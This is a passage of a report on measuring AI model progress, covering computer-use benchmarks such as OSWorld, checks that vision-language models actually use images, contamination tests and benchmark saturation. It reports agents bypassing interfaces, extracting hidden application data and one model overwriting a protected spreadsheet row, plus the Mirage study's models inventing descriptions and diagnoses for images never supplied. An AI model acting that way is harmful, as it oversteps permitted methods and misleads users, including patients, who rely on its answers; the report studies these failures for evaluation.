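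METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. An assessor can therefore rely on the doubling time for software tasks with a clear right answer, but shouldn't approve a system for "tasks up to two hours" just because its time horizon is two hours.

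### OSWorld, from 12% to 86%

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 369 tasks that use ordinary web and desktop applications on a real operating system. One script sets up the files and windows for each task, and another checks the result. The best model at launch completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. Models mainly struggled to find the right place on the screen and to work out how to use the applications.

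In July 2025, the developers repaired faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. They also began running submitted systems themselves under uniform settings, which started a new series of scores. Testers may skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which leaves 361.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to August 2026. The series below covers single models that worked from screenshots, without extra code or a text description of the screen, with up to 100 steps per task. Where the table has no release date for a model, the series gives the date of its test result, marked "by".

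| Model | Date | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | by April 2026 | 80.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86.0% |

The log-odds rose by 2.41 from the first row to the last, in less than 16 months. That is about 1.9 a year, roughly three times the latest rate on MMMU.

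When AI passed the human score depends on what counts as one system. In December 2025, Agent S3 reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing the best, beating the human score by less than one task. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. In February 2026, an agent built around Claude Opus 4.5 passed the human score with one attempt per task. Single models passed it in April, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3 80.4%. By August, Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent that could also run code had reached 90.2%. The human score dates from before the tasks were corrected, and people might do better on the corrected versions.

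Step limits also affect the measured rate of improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1% with 15 steps and 35.6% with 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% and 62.9%. The newer model led by 16 points with 15 steps and by 27 with 100. A tester who had kept the early 15-step limit would have missed much of the progress, because newer models make better use of extra steps.

The software around a model can raise its score more than upgrading the model does. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own with 100 steps, but 56.0% inside an agent framework called Agent S2.5. That 33-point gain is larger than the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

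### Scoring errors

Automatic checkers also reject some correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one the models disagreed on.

The reviewers found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 were wrong, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 29%. In eight of the ten, the agent had found a valid solution that the checker didn't recognise. The other two involved broken tasks, such as a request to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

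Only the eight valid solutions, 14% of the OSWorld failures, were completed work. If that share holds generally, a model with a recorded score of 60% has completed about 66% of the tasks. At a recorded 86%, the same share adds only 2 points. But the share of failures that are wrong verdicts probably rises as models improve, because they solve more of the solvable tasks while the impossible ones remain. Checkers may also accept bad work, but Dong and colleagues didn't review any runs recorded as successes, so the net error in OSWorld scores is unknown.

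The review also suggests that agents now fail for different reasons. The OSWorld developers, cited by Kwa and Cheng, attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Among the 122 genuine failures in the later review, only 13.9% came from errors in carrying out an action, including wrong clicks. The most common cause, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The two studies classified errors differently and covered different tests, but more accurate clicking probably explains part of the fast rise in OSWorld scores.

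### OSWorld 2.0

By June 2026, the best models scored about 80% or more on the original OSWorld test, and many of its tasks were too short to show whether a model could do a full piece of work. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced a replacement with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original, and nearly 70% take more than an hour.

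In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and looks up personal details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the model should ask the user, a role played by another AI model.

Epoch AI defines two scores for the test. The strict score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, so the two scores can differ widely. If each of 27 checkpoints were independent, a model with a 95% chance of passing each one would complete only 25% of tasks in full, and a model with a 98% chance would complete 58%. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but a small gain in the partial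 score can still produce a large jump in the strict score.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The partial score distinguishes better between weak models, so it suits testers who want to track progress. The strict score is more useful to anyone who plans to leave the model unsupervised, since a claim with one wrong account code may still be returned.

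Steel.dev, a site that collects results for AI agents, lists scores up to November 2026. Most come from developers who changed something about the test:

| System | Tester | Partial | Strict | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% | official, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 500 steps, maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August version, Meta's own harness |
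| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | not listed | offline subset, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | not listed | offline subset, simulated delays |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | agent framework |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | modified tasks and grading |

The August version changed some tasks and their grading, so even official results from June and the autumn may not be comparable. It is also unclear how the offline subset affects scores. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch and 65.7% on the subset. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, about the same as the 70.2% that OpenAI listed for the subset. Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could come entirely from such differences in testing.

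The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better supported. It is 13.5 points between the runs by XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark, and 14.9 points in Anthropic's own results. The strict score rose by 10.8 points between the first pair of runs, with a standard error of about 6 if the runs are treated as independent. With 108 tasks, the strict score can confirm only large gains. Repeated runs would help, but one run of Opus 4.8 through all the tasks cost about $7,800 at launch.

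### Testing the 2025 trend

The new results allow a rough check of the computer-use trend from early 2025. If a two-minute horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times in 18 months and reaches 45 minutes in September 2026. The same trend gives 27 minutes for June 2026, when OSWorld 2.0 appeared.

The results for short tasks fall below the trend. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. A model with a 27-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete 39% of 45-minute tasks and a larger share of shorter ones. A success rate of 22% on 30-minute tasks would mean a horizon of about seven minutes.

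Overall scores give a result much closer to the trend. If every task took the median 1.6 hours, Opus 4.8's strict score of 20.6% would imply a horizon of 20 minutes, and Opus 5's 31.4% a horizon of 39 minutes. Opus 5 was available by August 2026, when the trend predicted about 38 minutes.

The two methods disagree because task length is a poor guide to difficulty on this test, especially for short tasks. XLANG Lab rated a task easy for models if their average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for models and 44% were hard. For example, a person easily closes a moving pop-up, but a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. No model in this comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from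 software carry over only partly to computer use.

Other differences make the comparison approximate. XLANG Lab chose tasks with known difficulties, such as changing instructions and hidden information, so the tasks may be harder than their length suggests. The trend describes frontier models, but the launch tests didn't include Claude Fable 5, which was released in June. The starting point of two minutes came from an assumed slope, and the doubling time is also uncertain. Doubling every six months would give 16 minutes after 18 months, while doubling every three months would give more than two hours.

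The horizon for computer use has therefore probably grown by a factor of 3 to 20 since early 2025. That range is consistent with continued fast growth but too wide to confirm a four-month doubling time. An assessor who wants to estimate how soon a model will handle a particular office task would do better to run that task on successive models than to extrapolate this trend.

### Scientific images and project files

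Two benchmarks from November 2026 test visual work that starts from files. In both, the model can run code and use tools to inspect images.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, such as photographs of gels that separate proteins by weight. The company, which tests AI models independently, runs each question three times and counts it as correct only if all three answers are right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 103 correct questions (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra. A single run would partly hide how much less consistent Kimi K3.1 Pro is than GPT-6 Astra. Each answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi answered only 45% correctly all three times, compared with Astra's 63%.

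More inspection of an image doesn't reliably produce a better answer. In one question, models had to give the weight range of a faint protein spot. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to crop the image, raise the contrast, measure the positions of the reference bands and calculate a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons, inside the correct range of 40 to 50. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times over 27 turns and still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the spot. Over the whole test, Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, at 60%.

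The second benchmark, which Google DeepMind developed, tests how well models turn visual project files into finished documents. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes its 200 private tasks, which come from ten industries and use material such as architectural drawings, circuit diagrams and clinical scans. The model produces a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image, and an AI judge grades it against about 70 weighted criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%.

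Those percentages are the weighted share of the harder criteria that a model met. They are closer to OSWorld 2.0's partial score than to its strict one, and 57% doesn't mean 57% of the documents were ready to use. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, is also one of the models in the ranking, so an assessor should have people check a sample of its grades. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Neither benchmark can be used to measure a rate of progress yet, because the models on each were all tested at about the same time.

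### How tools change the measurement

When models can use tools, the amount spent per task also becomes part of the harness. On the project-file test, Fable 5.2 cost about $32 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon about $6, and their scores were three points apart. Testers should therefore set a spending limit as well as a step limit, or plot the best score available at each price.

Tools can replace the visual part of a task. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, files and direct connections to the software, while Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between those methods and the visible screen. These shortcuts can save time, but they sometimes damage the result. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding approved purchases.

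In 216 runs by the two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. A correct result may be enough for an employer if the method was permitted and safe, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can read a screen has to repeat the tasks with the shortcuts blocked.

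## Checking that a higher score comes from seeing

A vision-language model can score higher on an image test without seeing any better. A knowledgeable model can work out the answers to many questions from their wording alone, and newer models know more and reason better. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images. GPT-4V had scored 56.8% on the validation set with the images.

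The basic check is to rerun the test without the images, which gives the text-only baseline. Measuring this baseline takes little effort, but the result is easy to misread, so an assessor also needs image swaps and new test items.

### How a model can answer without looking

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied video questions that models could answer without the video. The first three rows below use their examples.

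| Source of the right answer | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Clue in the wording | A cookie "after being decorated" becomes "more colorful" | Withhold the image |
| World knowledge | A person descending a cliff relies on a rope | Withhold the image, or swap it for one with the opposite answer |
| Implausible options | Cooking oil goes into the wok, not onto the floor | Withhold the image, then the question; shuffle the options |
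| Pattern in the answer key | Over half the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2" | Train a text-only model on part of the test and score it on the rest |
| Contamination | The model has memorised the item | Use fresh items or altered images |

Some developers now build these checks in. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes one run without the images and another without the questions.

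Patterns in the answer key can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the test. Brown and colleagues trained a small video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it, so the model could have made most of the 20-point gain without using the video.

One way to find patterns that let a model answer without seeing the images is to split a test into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until every part has been scored. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU it made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-4o's success on that test came mostly from knowledge rather than from such patterns.

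Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training allows this. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by looking at the image is:

$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

H(A|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is also known. If a yes-or-no question leaves the answer at 50–50 and the image settles it, the image reduces the uncertainty by 0.69 nats. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, the image reduces it by only 0.33 nats. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn to decline to answer in those cases.

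### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, published in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent models 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no image attached. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The researchers counted a reply that did neither as a mirage, meaning a confident description of an image the model never received.

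Recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced mirages, descriptions of images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, when there was no image. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

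When a medical image was missing, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings. The researchers asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, and told it in the prompt that one image was attached. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The same could happen in a clinic if an image failed to upload.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on medical ones. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added.

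These percentages overstate how much the models could work out from text, because they include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Correcting both scores for guessing among four options lowers that figure to 45%.

Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it ranked above all the frontier models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. A top rank on this test is therefore no evidence that a model read the X-rays. The result doesn't show that the frontier models ignored them, because the text-only model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own style of question.

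A model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it used an image either, since the invented descriptions looked just like real ones. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that even when the image is present, the output alone can't show whether the model used it, so the paper compares answers with and without the image.

### Getting the text-only baseline right

The wording of the prompt can change the no-image baseline a lot. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model told to guess answers more cautiously, while one that behaves as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the questions. They did not test this explanation inside the model. A baseline measured with a "guess" prompt is probably too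 low.

Refusals can further lower a model's score without visual input. The VideoMME paper, which introduced a test of video understanding, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, although random guessing gives 25%. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues measured 41.4% and think the original prompt led the model to refuse. A tester should therefore try several prompts, use the highest score and report refusals separately.

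Refusals may also explain why two studies disagree about whether text-only scores are rising. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that the average text-only score across three video tests rose from 55.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Video-MMMU, the newer model scored 61.1% without the videos, close to the 65.8% that the best listed model from 2024 scored with them. But in the Mirage study, on all three benchmarks with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and higher with them.

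### The B-Clean remedy

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to filter an existing benchmark. The tester runs every model in the comparison without images and removes each question that at least one of them gets right. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions, plus any public training set, and removes whatever else it can answer. The tester then runs all the models with images on the remaining questions. The researchers skipped the optional step and got these results:

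| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

On the first two benchmarks, the only change in the models' order was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. They are one or two points apart on the filtered questions, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks.

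The filter also removes good questions. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time. A benchmark in which every question needed the image would then lose more than half its questions, so the 75% removed from MMMU-Pro is not the share that models can answer without the image.

Many of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scores below the 20% expected from guessing among MicroVQA's five options. B-Clean is suitable for comparing models at one date but not for measuring a trend, because each new model changes the set of questions.

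### Swapping the image: the chest radiography study

A swap keeps the question but replaces the image with one that changes the right answer. In June 2026, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues used swaps in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a finding, such as pneumonia, was present.

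One system was a text-only control, a medical model that received the questions but no X-rays. It scored 55.3%, which was higher than the scores of two models that received the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, and always answering yes would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8% because it usually answers yes.

The researchers therefore compared the systems on the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's accuracy on questions where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on questions where it is no. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

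The swap test repeated the questions about findings that each system had answered correctly, but with another patient's X-ray. In one version the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A system that reads the finding from the X-ray should keep its answer in the first version and change it in the second.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Answers changed, same-answer swap | Answers changed, opposite-answer swap | Difference |
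|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Text-only control | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |

The last column is the swap measure, which would be 100 for a system that always answered correctly and is 0 for any system that gives the same answer whatever the image. Gemma's figure differs slightly from the subtraction because it covers only questions Gemma answered under both swaps. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it changed. The top three systems do use the X-ray, but when a swap made their answer wrong, they still kept it about half the time.

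Removing the image would have been a less reliable test. Without an X-ray, Gemma declined to answer any question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When the top three models were given random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer they gave was "no", so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no".

A swap can't prove that a model looks at the right part of the image, because the two patients may differ in other ways. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) recounts a 2018 study of a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another collection.

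To test whether models relied on the relevant part of the image, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as evidence. This changed 17.5 to 33.5% of the top three models' correct answers, compared with 3 to 10% when they covered an equal area in a corner. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the image was read poorly.

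When Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens in *Seeing without Looking*, scores on a common hallucination test barely fell. But the model's internal support for an answer sometimes weakened even when the answer stayed the same.

Comparisons with experts also need both cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another 80 cases, where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time, and three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The study covers only open systems and mostly images only 224 pixels wide, so frontier models may do better.

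### Checking for contamination

A high score without images can indicate contamination. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tests vision-language models without images and compares each one to the language model it is built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model scored 25.7%. The researchers suspected that test items had leaked into the data used for training on images. But the language model scored 35.1% when it was first shown two worked examples, so about half of the gap may only reflect its trouble with the answer format.

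In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested such checks on models they had deliberately trained on the test items. They also developed a new check that alters the image so that a different option becomes correct. For example, an image generator changes the number on a speed-limit sign but keeps the rest of the scene. People then discard any picture that doesn't clearly show the new answer.

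The table gives results for one model, LLaVA-1.5, on questions from MMStar. "Light" training adjusts only a small set of added parameters. When the options are shuffled, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

| Version | Original | Altered image | Options shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | 26.1 | 19.4 |
| Contaminated, light training | 54.3 | 38.2 | 55.6 | 30.5 |
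| Contaminated, standard training | 50.7 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 8.7 |

Shuffling the answer options didn't lower the first contaminated version's score, so that test didn't detect the contamination. Withholding the image didn't detect it in the second version. Only the test with altered images detected it in both. Shuffling is still useful for finding models that favour an option because of its position.

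The clean model scored 31 points higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so a slightly contaminated model might also score higher on them and escape detection. Park and colleagues' models had seen every test item up to three times, which is probably more exposure than most accidental leaks cause.

The other option is to write new items. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) does this with new questions about existing images, and models did worst on those written directly from the picture. The paper notes that the new questions could simply be harder. An assessor can check this by also testing a model released before the original benchmark. If only the newer model does worse on the new items, contamination is the more likely explanation.

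### Separating the gains: a worked example

Suppose that a model scores 56% on an image test and its successor scores 84%. Without the images, they score 40% and 51%.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 56% | 84% | +28 |
| Without images | 40% | 51% | +11 |
| Difference | 16 | 33 | +17 |
| Share of the remaining questions answered with images | 27% | 67% | +40 |

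These figures show that the new model answers at least 33 of every 100 questions correctly only when it has the image, so text alone can't explain its score.

Vision could account for between 17 and 28 of the 28 points, depending on which questions the 11 extra text-only answers belong to. If the old model got those questions wrong even with the image, 17 of the newly correct answers depend on the image. If it already got them right with the image, all 28 do. This range assumes that the new model keeps every answer the old one had right, and that an image never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

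Images sometimes mislead models. In *PragMatch* (2026), three of four models did better without them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 13.4% with the image and 55.3% without. Subtracting the second score from the first would put vision's contribution at minus 42 points. If images can also mislead the models in the example, the old model could have answered anywhere from 16 to 56 questions correctly only with the image, and the new one from 33 to 49. These ranges overlap, so the tester can't tell from the totals whether the number rose, and needs each model's answer to each question, with and without the image.

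Subtraction also hides visual progress when the text-only score rises, because fewer questions are left for the image to help with. A better measure is the share of those remaining questions that the model answers with the image:

$$v=\frac{F-T}{1-T}$$

F is the score with images, T is the score without them, and v is the gain from images as a share of the largest gain possible, (F − T)/(100% − T). Correcting both scores for guessing leaves v unchanged. If v stays at two-thirds while T rises from 40% to 51%, the difference between the scores falls from 40 points to 33, although the model sees as well as before. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that the difference often stayed flat or fell between model generations, but that alone doesn't show that vision stopped improving.

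Even v can rise without the model seeing any better. A model may read a graph correctly but fail at the calculation that follows, and better reasoning would then raise its score only when the graph is present. To separate seeing from reasoning, the tester can replace each image with an accurate written description, as SpaceCast did with room layouts. If the old model still scores about 56%, its main weakness was reasoning, but if its score rises to about 84%, its weakness was seeing.

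The text-only score can also fall because a developer has taught the model to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to do this when the image was blank or wrong. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88% of such questions as if the image were valid, and afterwards 3 to 18%. One model also declined to answer for 3.5 to 25% of valid images, depending on the training run. This training makes a product safer, but it lowers T and so raises both the difference and v. Counting each refusal as a random guess reduces the distortion.

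### When knowledge and reasoning should count

People who use these models mostly want right answers, and knowledge and reasoning are part of the ability they want. Radiologists, too, use a patient's history and their knowledge of which diseases are common, as well as the image. Brown and colleagues allow for this view, saying that a designer who knows the text gives an answer away may rewrite the question or accept the bias.

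The argument holds when the same clues will be available in real use and the user doesn't mind how the model reached the answer. Knowing the usual height of a refrigerator helps in most kitchens, unlike knowing that the answer on VSI-Bench is usually "2", which helps only on that benchmark. Multiple-choice options cause a similar problem because a user who photographs a rash doesn't supply four diagnoses to choose from.

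It fails when the image is the only source of the fact, as with a serial number, the total on an invoice or a shadow on one patient's lung. An answer based on what is usual will be wrong in the unusual cases that the user needs to catch. It also fails when someone presents a rising score as evidence of better vision, for example to support the approval of medical software. For those uses, the assessor should ask for the results of the opposite-answer swap as well as the accuracy.

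## Deciding when a benchmark is used up

A benchmark can pass every check for contamination and for questions answerable from text alone, and still have little left to measure because the best models already get nearly all its valid items right. Testers who keep using it may mistake its flat scores for a slowdown in model improvement, but dropping a benchmark too early ends a series of scores that was still useful. When to retire one depends on what counts as saturation, and people use at least three definitions.

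### Human level, a fixed mark or loss of separation

Some researchers treat a benchmark as finished once a model matches human performance. This rule is easy to explain, but the result depends on which people took the test. On MMMU, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores above the middle human expert but just below the best one. Models' scores can also keep diverging after they pass human performance, as they have on OSWorld.

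A fixed score threshold can identify saturated benchmarks without human scores. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model scored 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated. The 25 unsaturated benchmarks included 15 from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older, and both use video.

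Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign of how fast benchmarks wear out. Part of the pattern probably arises because developers tend to adopt new benchmarks on which their models still have room to improve. The 80% mark is also not adjusted for a benchmark's score ceiling, which was only 57% on the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath. On MMMU, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the mark in March 2025, and newer models eliminated more than a third of the remaining errors within a year.

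*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's power to separate the best models. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. This definition suits anyone who measures progress, because a benchmark that meets both conditions can no longer show it. If the benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, saturation may also mean that models have mastered the skill.

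Informal signs are less reliable. Deveci and Ataman noticed that developers often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on two older text benchmarks, MMLU and MATH-500, which the strongest models have nearly solved. But developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, according to the same paper.

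Published labels can be just as hard to interpret. AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers* lists the saturation status of that 12,175-item image benchmark simply as "Yes". To rely on such a label, an assessor needs to know the rule used to assign it and the date of the results.

### Saturated, or stuck on a low plateau

Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models score alike on a benchmark but well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives. In conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. Each of its puzzles shows a few grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule.

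ARC-AGI also shows how quickly a saturation label can go out of date. Akhtar and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, while AIMS's *ARC-AGI*, which covers versions 1 and 2, marks it as saturated. The two sources may have used different rules or results from different dates.

A tester who checked only whether scores were close would have thought two of the image benchmarks described earlier were used up. Every model scored zero on its first attempt at ZeroBench. Scores on ClockBench plateaued early, and a tester who retired the benchmark then would have missed the jump with GPT-5.4.

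Human scores help show whether models have stalled because they've reached a benchmark's ceiling, though matching the human score is a poor test of whether the benchmark is used up. People get 90.7% on ClockBench, so its ceiling must be at least that high, and models at 15% are stuck for some other reason. Without a human score, the tester has to estimate the ceiling by checking the answer keys.

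### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also turn closeness at the top into a number. The calculation uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. It starts with the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

$$SE_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is 0.5 by default, which makes the effective size the square root of the real one. The next step divides the gap by its standard error and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

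$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that.

Take a test with 900 items, the size of MMMU's validation set, on which the best model scores 89.3% and the fifth 86%. The gap is 3.3 points, and the index depends almost entirely on how many items the formula counts:

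| | Default: effective size 30 | Full size: 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Gap divided by its error (R) | 0.39 | 2.13 |
| Saturation index (S) | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Level | high | low |

The gap is statistically significant at the usual 95% level (R above 1.96) when R is calculated with the full size, but the same scores put the benchmark among the highly saturated ones when the default is used.

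Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the item count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With full sizes, the largest tests would have tiny errors and would almost never count as saturated. Using the square root is a reasonable way to compare very different tests, but it doesn't estimate the real error in a score. The default formula treats a benchmark of 810,000 items as if it had 900.

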